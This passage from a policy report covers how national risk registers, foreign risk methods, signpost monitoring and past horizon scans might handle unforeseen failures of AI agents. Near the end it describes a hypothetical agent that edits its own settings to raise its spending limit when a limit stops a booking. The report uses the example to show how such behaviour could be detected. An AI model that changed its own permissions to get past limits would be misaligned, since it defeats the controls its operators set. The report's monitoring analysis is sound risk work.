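This link works only for acute risks already in the register. The owner of the water-failure risk has to consider how AI might affect the water supply. But if AI could cause a sudden emergency unlike any in the register, no risk owner has to consider it, so someone would have to propose it as a new risk.

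### The test a new risk must pass

Under internal guidance from before 2022, a department writes a rationale for its proposal and cites original sources. Acceptable evidence includes lessons from emergencies or exercises, new research, and changes that make Britain more vulnerable. A steering group from across government then discusses the proposal.

The risk must be serious enough to count as a civil emergency or a threat to national security. A non-malicious risk generally needs at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The threshold in the 2016 guidance was 1 in 20,000 over five years, which is almost the same. For an attack, officials need credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out, and that Britain is vulnerable.

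The probability threshold is low. If that threshold still applies, the register's lowest likelihood band runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 500 over five years, so one risk in that band could be up to 40 times as likely as another. But someone has to produce evidence that a new risk meets the threshold, and a low threshold doesn't help if nobody can estimate the risk's probability.

In practice, a new risk needs an owner, a scenario that officials can describe and a likelihood they can estimate. The science and technology department is a plausible owner for AI risk because it keeps its own AI risk register, which Jarvis told Parliament includes loss-of-control scenarios. The other two conditions are harder to meet for a failure that nobody has described yet.

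Suppose an official in that department suspects that AI agents will one day fail in a way nobody has anticipated. If she proposes "an unforeseen failure of AI agents", her colleagues can't assess it because, like "terrorism", it is too broad for them to tell how many people it would affect, for how long, or which services would stop. If she instead writes that agents in hospital booking systems cancel all planned operations in England for two weeks, her colleagues can estimate the impact. But she has had to invent the failure, and she has no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

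Even with good evidence, the steering group might object. It asks whether a scenario has consequences that no existing risk covers, or is significantly more likely than existing risks with similar consequences. If the hospital failure would have much the same effects as an ordinary computer outage, the group could decide that the existing entry is enough. This is a sensible way to keep the list short, but it makes new failure modes harder to find, because officials distinguish risks mainly by their consequences rather than by the mechanisms that define failure modes.

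Officials sometimes give separate entries to risks that could have the same consequence. The 2026 register has one entry for a failure of the water supply and a new one for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, though both could leave people without water. Officials added the new entry to reflect attacks already reported in the water sector.

An unfamiliar risk can still pass the test if it belongs to a familiar class. Nobody can describe the unknown pathogen called Disease X, but past pandemics have been numerous and similar enough for officials to describe the likely consequences of another and estimate how often one might occur. Frontier AI has existed for only a few years, which is too short a record to support a similar estimate for its most serious failures.

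When a proposal narrowly fails, officials place it "under review" and reconsider it later. The list of these proposals would help measure the register's sensitivity, because it could show whether officials had considered an event missing from the register or had never thought of it.

### Preparing for consequences whatever the cause

The government does not claim that the register is complete. In the guide to the 2026 edition, it accepts that "we cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold" and says it therefore prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the disruption of essential services. The scenarios are a sample that planners can use to work out what they might need, including stockpiles and expert response teams.

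Preparing for consequences that different emergencies share is the best answer to the objection that the register can't include unknown failures. This answer is largely convincing for the first days of an emergency but weaker for recovery. When a storm cuts the power to a hospital's computers, staff can work on paper until the power returns and then switch the machines back on. If an AI agent caused the failure, switching them on might restart the damage, so staff would first need to know what the agent had changed and whether it still had access.

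The scenarios also influence which consequences planners expect. Before Covid-19, officials modelled their worst-case pandemic on influenza. They have since widened their approach to cover all five routes of disease transmission. A new kind of AI failure could similarly last longer than any outage on the list, or affect services planners expected to use in the response.

Several emergencies at once would be harder still. Under the older guidance, officials scored only single events, and risk owners separately described which other risks might share a cause or make the effects worse. Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *National Security* that the government encourages policy makers to identify such links at every update. The guide to the 2026 register advises organisations to check whether their plans would work if, for example, power and water failed together. The same check would be useful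 for a fault in an AI model that hospitals, banks and water companies all use. A plan to move staff or equipment from one service to another may not work if the fault affects both.

### Swiss, Dutch and European alternatives

Switzerland gives experts more influence over the numbers. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) starts with a broad catalogue of hazards, which officials usually revise every five or six years using a study of long-term trends and other organisations' reports, including Swiss Re's SONAR. From this catalogue they select hazards that have caused disasters in Switzerland, those that have caused major damage abroad and could plausibly do so at home, and those that merely have the potential to cause a disaster, such as an attack with a radiological bomb.

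For each selected hazard, officials outline a significant, a major and an extreme scenario, and assess the major one in detail. Between six and 25 experts attend each workshop. They write down most of their estimates separately, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest. The experts with the lowest and highest estimates then explain their reasoning, and everyone may revise theirs. If the group still can't agree, officials use the average or the median. This is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of combining expert judgements.

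The experts assess 12 kinds of damage, which officials convert into Swiss francs and add up. A death counts as 7.4 million francs, and each day a person goes without an essential good or service counts as 500 francs. If 10,000 people had no drinking water for ten days, that would add 50 million francs, about the same as seven deaths.

The Swiss method makes it easier to include a hazard with no past cases, because officials rely entirely on experts' judgement when there is no earlier estimate of its likelihood. But the experts still need a scenario to discuss, and their estimate, which may be the consensus of only a dozen people, can look as reliable as one calculated from centuries of earthquakes.

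Switzerland's latest national risk analysis covers 44 hazards, according to a summary page from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (*National risk analysis*, 2026). Officials removed data centre outages because they considered them less critical than five years earlier. A few months later, Britain added two data infrastructure risks to its own register, one for a cyber attack and one for disruption. The two countries may depend on data centres in different ways, but the contrast suggests that even a detailed method leaves a lot to judgement.

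The Netherlands gives less of the work to ministries. Its national risk analysis, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), was written by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of seven organisations: four research institutes, two intelligence services and the justice ministry's research centre. Because the network's analysts write the scenarios, they can include a danger that no ministry has adopted. They wrote more than 60, often several for one threat, such as a small terrorist attack by one person and a large one at several locations. They describe the scenarios as illustrations and do not try to cover every form a threat could take.

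The network also discusses "slumbering threats", which it says need monitoring and early detection, and "wild cards", a term in futures research for improbable events with large consequences. Dutch analysts can therefore record a concern before they are able to score it.

Their scores can still become outdated quickly. Experts assessed the scenarios in January and February 2022, around the time Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The analysts recognised that the war had changed the likelihood of several scenarios, including a temporary occupation of a European Union member state, but they did not change the scores, which would have required new expert sessions. Security Management's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* reports that the network later reviewed how the threats had developed over two years. In its international security strategy for 2026–2030, the Dutch government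 still treats the 2022 analysis as part of its government-wide framework. Such a slow cycle is a greater problem for AI because developers may release several generations of models between editions.

Muench, Whyte and colleagues (2024) started from imagined futures instead of known hazards in *Risks on the horizon*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They described several worlds greatly changed by new developments and asked what could go wrong in each. From these, they identified 40 risks, grouped them into ten clusters and traced developments that might lead to them. In a Delphi survey on scope and severity, experts judged three of the 40 to be potentially existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans".

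This approach can include a danger that has no precedent and that no ministry is responsible for, so it is the most open of these methods to unfamiliar risks. But a description as broad as "loss of power by humans" is much less useful to an emergency planner than a scenario in which 360,000 properties flood. Before a British department could propose this risk for the register, someone would have to describe who or what takes the power, how, and over what period.

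## Signpost monitoring and how much warning it can give

Once planners have described a danger in enough detail, they can choose signposts for it and measure them repeatedly. Each trigger must come early enough for the response to work, so the value of the warning depends partly on how long the response takes.

### Three ways to choose a signpost

In about 1948, American intelligence agencies began writing indicator lists of what the Soviet Union would probably do before starting a war. Some items followed from logic, since any army must supply its troops and order them forward. Others came from what analysts knew of Soviet military practice, and some of the most useful came from what Soviet forces had done in recent crises. The items were specific. A list might break "mobilisation of manpower" into a dozen steps that an observer could look for.

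Even a major crisis involves only a small part of the actions on such a list, and intelligence services detect only some of those. Analysts also tried to sort the actions by how long before an attack they would occur, but mostly gave this up because the same action can occur months before an attack or just before it. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in May, whereas the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

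Proctor (2024), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, writes that intelligence services warn in order to prompt and enable an informed response. By that standard, an analyst who notices a troop movement but tells nobody who can act on it has not given a warning.

Assumption-based planning starts from an organisation's own plans instead of an enemy's. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how the research organisation RAND developed the method for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions on which a plan depends and look for plausible changes that would make each one false. They then choose signposts that would show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. They also plan "shaping actions", which make an assumption less likely to fail, or more likely if they would welcome its failure, and "hedging actions", which prepare the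 organisation in case it fails anyway.

One of their examples comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic. The case for the platform depended on gas prices staying high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of their gas market, and Shell's planners worried that better political relations would end the limit and let in cheap Soviet gas. They looked for people who might lead a Soviet reform movement and identified, among others, Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. While watching for this sign, Shell also made an extra effort to reduce the platform's cost. The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner. Because it is a single success, it does not show how often such signposts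 fail.

Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be a clear indication, but their own workshop for the army showed that such signposts can be hard to find. Participants found fairly clear signs that other countries were learning to defeat American long-range weapons, because armies demonstrate new technology before they deploy it, and the usual delay between the two gives a rough schedule. They had much more trouble with a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper. Despite a determined effort, they found no single event that would clearly signal this change. One UN intervention would prove little, and even seven in a row might not settle the matter.

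*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a planning session in which military officers argued for more than 90 minutes over what would count as an unambiguous indicator. Each officer proposed a definition that the others rejected. The article concludes that planners should not rely on receiving an unambiguous warning.

People who plan for floods and climate change usually know what the danger is but not how fast it will grow. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes plans that combine inexpensive early steps with larger options for later. Such a plan works only if somebody detects the relevant changes in time to choose among the options. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes four criteria for signposts,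 the measures that planners monitor. Each signpost should bear on a decision (relevance) and be something that someone can observe (observability). The set should cover the important uncertainties (completeness) without including measures that add nothing (parsimony).

### A flood plan from assumption to action

London's flood defences show how these pieces work together. The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, which runs it, closes the gates when it expects a tide high enough to flow over the river walls upstream. The agency's plan for the estuary runs to the end of the century, and one part of it fits RAND's steps well.

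| Step | In the Thames plan |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The existing upstream walls are high enough, because the Barrier can shut out dangerous tides |
| How it could fail | The sea rises, and the Barrier closes too often for engineers to maintain it properly |
| Signpost | Number of closures a year |
| Trigger | An average of 50 closures a year |
| Action | Raise the upstream walls, so that higher tides can pass without a closure |

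The Environment Agency projects when closures will reach the limit of 50 a year on average, and sets a deadline for finishing the walls before then. The original deadline was 2065, but the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives 2050. The agency must also choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier itself. According to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the chosen option must be working by 2070, and design and construction take so long that the agency must decide by 2040.

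The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of ten years of monitoring, reports no statistically significant increase in Thames Barrier closures. It says the upstream walls might need raising earlier because the agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of today's spring tides. Closures were the signpost, but the agency could act before they increased because it understood how a rising sea would lead to more of them.

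### How noise delays a warning

The number of closures varies greatly from year to year with the weather and the tides. The Barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, 24 times in 2000–01 and 20 times in 2002–03, but no more than ten times in any other year up to 2020. A planner who mistook the 2013–14 figure for the average would have concluded in 2014 that the trigger had been reached.

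A simple formula gives the time needed to distinguish a trend from this kind of noise. Suppose that a quantity rises by *b* a year and that individual years scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of *s*. After *n* yearly readings, the uncertainty in the measured trend (its standard error) is about *s* × √12 / *n*^(3/2). An analyst who wants the trend to be at least *z* standard errors from zero therefore needs about

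*n* = (12 *z*² *s*² / *b*²)^(1/3) years.

Analysts often use *z* = 2, which gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when there is no trend. The published counts for the Barrier imply noise of roughly nine closures a year, so *s* = 10 is a reasonable round number. With these values, an analyst would need about 17 years of data to detect closures rising by one a year, or about six years if they rose by five a year.

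Faster trends are easier to detect but reach the limit sooner. The Barrier closed about 200 times in its first 38 years, roughly five times a year. The table shows what would happen if closures began to rise steadily from that rate.

| Rise in closures per year | Years to detect the trend | Years to reach an average of 50 | Years left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 45 | 28 |
| 2 | 11 | 23 | 12 |
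| 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who has to build something, because a city could stock sandbags in three years but could hardly raise long stretches of river wall.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. After *n* years, the measured trend is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so the analyst has only an even chance of having detected it. *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1987) shows how to calculate this chance for populations of wild animals. For a 90% chance, the 2 in the formula becomes about 3.3, which raises the 17 years to about 24 and the six to about eight. That leaves one year to act in the fastest case.

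The formula also assumes a straight-line trend, a constant method of measurement, and noise that is independent from year to year. Real noise often persists, as when a dry year follows another dry year. If the correlation between one year's noise and the next is 0.3, detecting the trend takes about 21 years instead of 17.

*Factors affecting the detection of trends*, by Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), allows for this persistence in environmental data. They find that, with typical noise and persistence, detecting a change of 5% per decade takes from about ten years to more than 20. The simple formula gives ten to 20 years for the same trend if yearly noise is between about 2% and 6% of the average level, so its results are at least roughly realistic.

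Planners can shorten the wait by taking more readings or choosing a less noisy measure. Monthly readings with the same independent noise would cut the 17 years to about seven. The Thames plan also measures sea level directly. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency could see this acceleration in its tide records while closures still showed no clear trend.

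Adding many more signposts, however, makes false alarms more likely. The agency follows 27 sub-indicators. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a false trend, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 75%. The real figure is probably lower because some of the measures move together, but a planner who watches dozens of measures should still expect some to look alarming by chance.

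Dewar and colleagues offer a test for whether to wait for a signpost before acting. The planner estimates how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could foresee the failure, and how long the response would take. Waiting is reasonable if the warning would leave enough time to respond, or if the response is quick enough to help even after the assumption has failed. Otherwise, the organisation should consider acting now. Securing land for a new Thames barrier is one example, since the agency needs the land whether or not closures have started to rise.

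### How review intervals add to the delay

A measurement gives no warning until someone looks at it. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check the Thames indicators every five years and review the whole plan every ten. These intervals are probably short enough for a sea that rises a few millimetres a year, but not for frontier AI.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests frontier models, including their ability to carry out cyber attacks. In September 2026 a ministerial statement to Parliament, HCWS314, cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably had doubled every five months. Quinn, a journalist at the technology news site DIGIT, reports that two ministers gave a faster rate in an open letter to British businesses, saying that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four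 months.

The last two editions of Britain's National Risk Register came out 18 months apart, in January 2025 and July 2026. If the length of tasks the best model could complete doubled every five months throughout, it would have grown by a factor of 2^(18/5), or about 12, between editions, for example from one hour to 12 hours. If it doubled every four months, the factor would be about 23. Over the five-year interval of the Thames plan, the factor would be about 4,100 even with doubling every five months.

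Tasks 12 times as long are not necessarily 12 times as dangerous, and past growth may not continue. The institute can report to ministers before a new register is published, but local planners and businesses that rely on the published edition could have an outdated description of AI.

A planner can allow for the delay by setting the trigger lower. If capability doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be the dangerous level divided by 2^((*review interval* + *response time*)/*d*). Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete eight-hour attacks, that defenders need six months to prepare, and that *d* is five months. With a review every three months, the trigger should be about 2 hours 20 minutes. With a review every 18 months, it should be about 17 minutes, so defenders would have to respond to models far weaker than the dangerous ones.

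Noise also delays detection of this trend, even though the trend is fast. Suppose someone tests the newest models every month and a typical result is wrong by a factor of two in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, the detection formula gives about 11 months to confirm that capability is doubling every five months, and capability more than quadruples in that time. Showing that it is doubling every four months rather than every five would take about 27 months. The two British figures may therefore not conflict, and the delay from waiting to learn which is right could do officials more harm than the answer would do them good.

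### Proposals for AI warning signs

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to choose warning signs for AI. They called these signs "canaries", after the birds miners used to detect bad air. Experts would draw a diagram of possible milestones, with arrows from each one to the developments it would make easier. A milestone with many outgoing arrows would make a good canary, because reaching it would bring many other developments closer. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the idea with harms from language models and with progress towards machines as capable as people. They hoped that early warnings would give the public time to influence how governments regulate AI.

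AI developers later adopted a related idea, though not necessarily from this proposal. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework that tied new safeguards to particular levels of capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. These thresholds are triggers, but the companies write the frameworks themselves, so the public has much less influence than Cremer and Whittlestone wanted.

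Most of the thresholds concern dangers that people had already described, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyber attack. Methods for less familiar dangers remain tentative. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that governments increasingly need warning of the unintended uses and unanticipated effects of new technology, but they describe their framework for this as provisional.

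### Whether general signposts can cover unknown failures

Signposts, like issue-centred scans, depend on someone already suspecting how a failure could happen. Cold War analysts watched for troop movements because they already suspected an invasion, and the Environment Agency counts the Barrier's closures because it understands how a rising sea affects the Barrier. In assumption-based planning, planners work out how an assumption could fail before they choose what to watch. If their list leaves out some uncertainties, nobody can fully check whether the set of signposts is complete.

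Planners can try to widen the range of mechanisms they suspect. In RAND's work for the army, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Each had to guess the army's new role after asking only ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The researchers wanted to stop the experts from extending current trends. The experts' questions, such as whether the army had taken on more missions at home, showed which changes they thought could matter. But the researchers had no systematic procedure for working out which changes would break which assumptions, and they described that step as creative.

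They also advise planners not to discard unlikely changes too early. The army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could imagine several ways for this to end, including a Soviet conquest of Europe, a request from European governments to leave, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat. The last would not have seemed the most plausible, but it is what happened. The method can help with mechanisms that people have imagined and then dismissed, but it helps less with those that nobody has imagined. Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes it as a tool for reducing "avoidable surprises", a more modest aim than preventing all surprises.

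An AI agent's autonomy, measured for example by how long it works without a person checking it, is better evidence of how much harm a failure could do than of whether one is near. An agent that runs for two days can do more damage before anyone notices than one that runs for two minutes, whether it fails by raising its own spending limit or in some way nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to make precautions stricter as autonomy grows. But autonomy could rise for years without any new kind of failure, or a new failure could appear in an agent with little autonomy.

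Unexplained behaviour is more promising, because an unknown failure might first appear as something odd. Intelligence analysts have long kept chronologies of unusual events, including some they don't yet understand. They enter each event under the date it happened rather than the date the report arrived. Events that seemed unrelated at first sometimes form a pattern.

The difficulty for an AI developer would be the number of oddities. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month and engineers can't readily explain what happened in one of every 1,000. If five of the resulting 1,000 unexplained tasks are early examples of a new failure mode, "unexplained behaviour" has a positive predictive value of 0.5%. Engineers would also have to revise their idea of normal behaviour with each new model.

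Some failures may give no warning. Dewar and colleagues discuss the anti-tank weapons that surprised armies in the 1973 Arab–Israeli War, when the first clear sign that existing tactics no longer worked came in battle. They conclude that such a danger calls for hedging immediately. For an AI agent, that could mean limiting what it can spend or delete before anyone has found a reason to distrust it.

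General signposts work best as a reason to look more closely. Dewar and colleagues allow for signposts that planners begin to monitor only after another one has changed, and a developer could do the same. Suppose a travel company's engineers notice that an agent's spending limit has risen and can't find anyone who raised it. They investigate and learn that the agent can edit its own settings and does so when a limit prevents it from finishing a booking. Now that they know the mechanism, they can count how often agents try to change their own permissions and block the edits after the first attempt. Other companies that use the same model can do this before their own agents overspend, provided the travel company tells them.

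## Past horizon scans scored against what happened

The most useful checks on past horizon scans come from medicine and ecology, where scanners choose from named drugs, devices or species, and researchers can later look up what happened to each one. These are favourable conditions, so scanners looking for a new kind of AI failure would probably do worse.

### Health technologies

An unexpected new drug or device can upset a health service's budget. The National Horizon Scanning Centre, at the University of Birmingham, gave the English health department advance notice of technologies that might matter. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated the centre's predictions the way doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. It compared the predicted impact of each technology with experts' opinions, three to five years later, of its actual impact.

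Sensitivity was 71% and specificity 73%, but only 14% of the flagged technologies turned out to matter much (the positive predictive value). Of the unflagged technologies, 98% turned out not to matter much (the negative predictive value). The table below is reconstructed from these percentages and also reproduces the confidence intervals that Simpson and colleagues published.

| | Large impact | No large impact | Total |
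|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 84 | 86 |
| Total | 7 | 115 | 122 |

The sensitivity figure is based on seven technologies, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 92%. If the experts overlooked the importance of only three of the 84 technologies in the "correct silence" cell, the true sensitivity was 50%.

The 98% is only about four percentage points above the figure for all the technologies, about 94% of which had no large impact. Still, the centre did better than chance. It flagged 36 technologies, about 30% of the total. Picking 36 at random would have caught about two of the seven important ones on average, with a roughly 2% chance of catching five or more.

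Simpson and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable, with two reservations. Expert opinion is an imperfect measure of a technology's actual impact. The centre's warnings were also meant to help the health service control how quickly it adopted new technologies, so the warnings themselves may have limited the impact of some of the 31 technologies counted as false alarms.

Packer and colleagues (2012) reviewed a longer period in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity in the United Kingdom* and gave a false positive rate of 60%. This is probably the share of the centre's reports that came to nothing, because a review of a centre's output starts from the technologies it reported. Positive predictive value would then be 40%. That would not show that the centre had improved on its earlier 14%, since the two figures may be based on different definitions of success, and far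 more drugs reach the market than change how a health service treats its patients. In diagnostic testing, however, the false positive rate is the share of non-events wrongly flagged. If the paper used the term that way, specificity was 40%, far below the earlier 73%.

A Spanish evaluation used a more concrete outcome, whether a technology later received a full assessment. This is a detailed study that helps health authorities decide whether to adopt a technology. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) covers the 338 emerging non-drug technologies that RedETS, Spain's network of health technology assessment agencies, identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those from the main sources (the medical press, the PubMed database and industry), 31% had received a full assessment. RedETS had identified each of the assessed technologies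 three years before the assessment.

Three years is a useful lead time. The 31% may be too low, because technologies identified near the end of the period had little time to reach a full assessment. But the agencies that scan also carry out assessments, so an early notice could itself have led to one. The figure also doesn't measure sensitivity, which would require counting the full assessments of technologies the scanners missed.

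*Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the methods for forecasting health technologies and found that the accuracy of the predictions remained unclear. The later Spanish figure adds a little evidence, but the 2004 study is still unusual in having numbers for all four cells of the table.

### How much a warning means when events are rare

The centre's low positive predictive value follows from its sensitivity (*Se*), its specificity (*Sp*) and the base rate (*p*), which is the share of all candidates that turn out to matter. *N* is the number of candidates a panel considers.

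Of these, *N* × *p* will matter, and the panel flags a share *Se* of them. That gives *N* × *p* × *Se* correct alarms. The other *N* × (1 − *p*) will not matter, but the panel wrongly flags a share 1 − *Sp* of them, which gives *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) false alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels *N* and leaves

PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)).

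For the Birmingham centre, *p* was 7 in 122, or 5.7%. The numerator is 0.714 × 0.057, or 0.041. The denominator is that number plus the false alarms, 0.27 × 0.943 or 0.254, which makes 0.295. The result is 0.041 / 0.295, or 14%.

The same formula shows what would happen if the centre's staff, with the same skill, looked for something rarer.

| Candidates that turn out to matter | Positive predictive value | Flags for each correct alarm |
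|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 7 in 122 (the actual rate) | 14% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.6% | 38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.26% | 380 |

Equivalently, a flag multiplies the odds that a candidate will matter by *Se* / (1 − *Sp*), whatever the base rate. For the centre, this multiplier is about 2.65, so a candidate with odds of 1 to 999 before the flag has odds of about 1 to 377 after it. The interval around the centre's sensitivity is wide, so the true multiplier could be as low as 1.3, which would make a flag almost worthless, or as high as 3.4.

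Better judgement can compensate for rarity only if it is extremely accurate. If one candidate in 1,000 matters, a panel with 71% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.93%, or one false alarm for every 1,400 harmless candidates, for half of its warnings to come true. No evaluated scan comes close to that specificity.

The cost of responding to each flag determines whether 380 flags for one correct warning is too many. Suppose an AI developer's panel flags possible failures, one in 380 flags is correct, and a real failure would cost £100 million. If engineers can check each flag with a £10,000 test, the developer spends about £3.8 million to find each real failure, which is worthwhile if it can then prevent the failure. If each flag instead delays a product at a cost of £1 million, the developer spends £380 million to avoid a £100 million loss.

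These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as events become rarer. Both might well get worse, because rare events are often unfamiliar, and experts have had less chance to learn what distinguishes them.

### Invasive species and the misses

In 2013, ecologists reviewed 591 non-native species not yet established in Great Britain and agreed on a ranked list of 92 that seemed likely to arrive within ten years, establish populations and harm native wildlife. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues checked the list in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (*Journal of Applied Ecology*, 2025). By the end of 2022, 31 of the 92 species (34%) had arrived.

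| Rank in 2013 | Species listed | Species that arrived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 24% |

The experts were good at picking the species most likely to arrive, but below the top ten their ranking was much less useful for predicting arrivals. The list would have helped an official with money to prepare for ten species, but preparing for all 92 would have meant spending much of the money on species that did not arrive.

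Unusually, Peyton and colleagues also looked for new arrivals that the experts had not listed. They found 112, so the list had included only 31 of 143 new arrivals, or 22%. That figure understates the scan's sensitivity, because the experts were looking only for harmful species and most of the 112 are probably harmless. A quick review suggested that 24 of the 112 may do harm and that another 22 are less certain cases. If all 31 listed arrivals count as harmful, the experts had flagged between 40% and 56% of the harmful arrivals, depending on how many of those 22 prove harmful.

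A scan can miss a species because the experts considered it but left it off the shortlist, or because it was never among the 591 candidates. These two failures call for different remedies. Peyton and colleagues do not report how many of the 112 species fell into each group, but their numbers put some limits on the split.

If all 112 were among the 499 species that the experts considered and rejected, then about 22% of the rejected species arrived, compared with 34% of those on the shortlist, which would be a rather weak result. If none of the 112 had been candidates, then every candidate that arrived was on the shortlist, and the experts missed the 112 only because they never considered them. Specificity hardly changes, at 86% in the first case and 89% in the second, but sensitivity among the candidates could be anything from 22% to 100%.

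The experts would need better judgement or more evidence if they had rejected many of the 112, but a longer list if they had never considered them. Peyton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the misses, including a lack of information on a species' effects, not knowing that anyone was trading it, and having no specialist in its taxonomic group. Participants in a later British scan called for a critical review of why earlier lists had omitted some arrivals, such as the blood cockle (Roy, Rorke and colleagues, 2025, *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species*).

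Most other scans do not allow even this much. To count misses, a researcher needs an independent record of what happened, such as Britain's database of non-native species, and a rule for deciding which events were within the scan's scope. To tell the two kinds of miss apart, the researcher also needs the candidates that the panel discarded, which few organisations publish. According to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, people who scan for new health technologies still lack standard guidance for reporting how they identify, select and prioritise them.

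Even the species records have gaps. Greater white-toothed shrews reached Britain before 2015 but were first identified there in 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed. A researcher who scored a list in 2020 would have recorded that the species had not arrived. Such gaps can make a scan look more accurate than it was, because people look harder for the species on its list. The British government used the 2013 list to design alert schemes for the public, so recorders probably found listed species sooner than unlisted ones.

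Where possible, the specialists who had led the original groups also judged which species had arrived. This kept the standards consistent, but they were judging their own predictions. In 2021, for instance, someone saw a lionfish in British waters but did not catch it. The 2013 list included one species of lionfish, and a different one is spreading through the Mediterranean. Peyton and colleagues counted the sighting as an arrival. One doubtful case barely affects the total, but it shows that scoring still involves judgement even when a prediction names a species.

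The choice of outcome matters far more. The 2013 experts predicted that the species would arrive, establish populations and do harm, but the 34% measures only arrival. Nine of the 92 species had established populations by the end of 2022, and officials had eradicated three more. If a prediction counts as correct only when the species has a lasting population, positive predictive value falls to 10%.

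Under that stricter test, which counts only established species, the scan's best result would be a false alarm. The yellow-legged hornet, which kills honeybees and other pollinators, was in the top ten in 2013. Officials set up an alert system for it, and recorders found the first one in 2016. By the end of 2023, teams had destroyed 109 nests and the hornet had still not established itself, probably in large part because of the early warning.

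### Conservation topics and who decides what came true

The species scan started from names, but other conservation scientists have tried the harder task of finding topics their colleagues have barely noticed. Sutherland and Ockendon, two of the organisers, explain in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that the idea came partly from a surprise over biofuels. In 2006, President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels and the European Union followed with similar policies, but conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm. Sutherland and Ockendon thought they could have foreseen the issue if they had been looking.

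The first scan, in 2009, produced 15 topics. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reassessed them in *Ten years on*, using short reviews of each topic, trends in the number of scientific and news articles, and a round of expert scoring. Five topics, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

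Positive predictive value is therefore 33% if only widespread effects count, and 73% if moderate ones do too. In their blog post, Sutherland and Ockendon use an even looser standard, writing that "almost all" the topics had increased in importance. The sample is small. Five of the 15 topics had widespread effects, so the long-run rate for topics of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%.

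Some of these topics were identified before they were widely known. When researchers questioned conservation organisations in 2010, about three-quarters had not heard of microplastics as an issue and about half had not heard of synthetic meat. The topics' obscurity is better evidence of foresight than the overall score, since a panel could score well by choosing familiar problems that are bound to grow.

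However, attention is an uncertain measure of effects. Synthetic meat was among the five most successful topics, and people had written a great deal about it by 2019, but meat grown from animal cells was first sold commercially in December 2020, almost two years after the review. A published scan can also add to the attention that its organisers later count as evidence of success. The work of conservation organisations is a more demanding test. Sutherland and colleagues found that the share of organisations working on a topic had risen for nine of the 15 topics and fallen for six.

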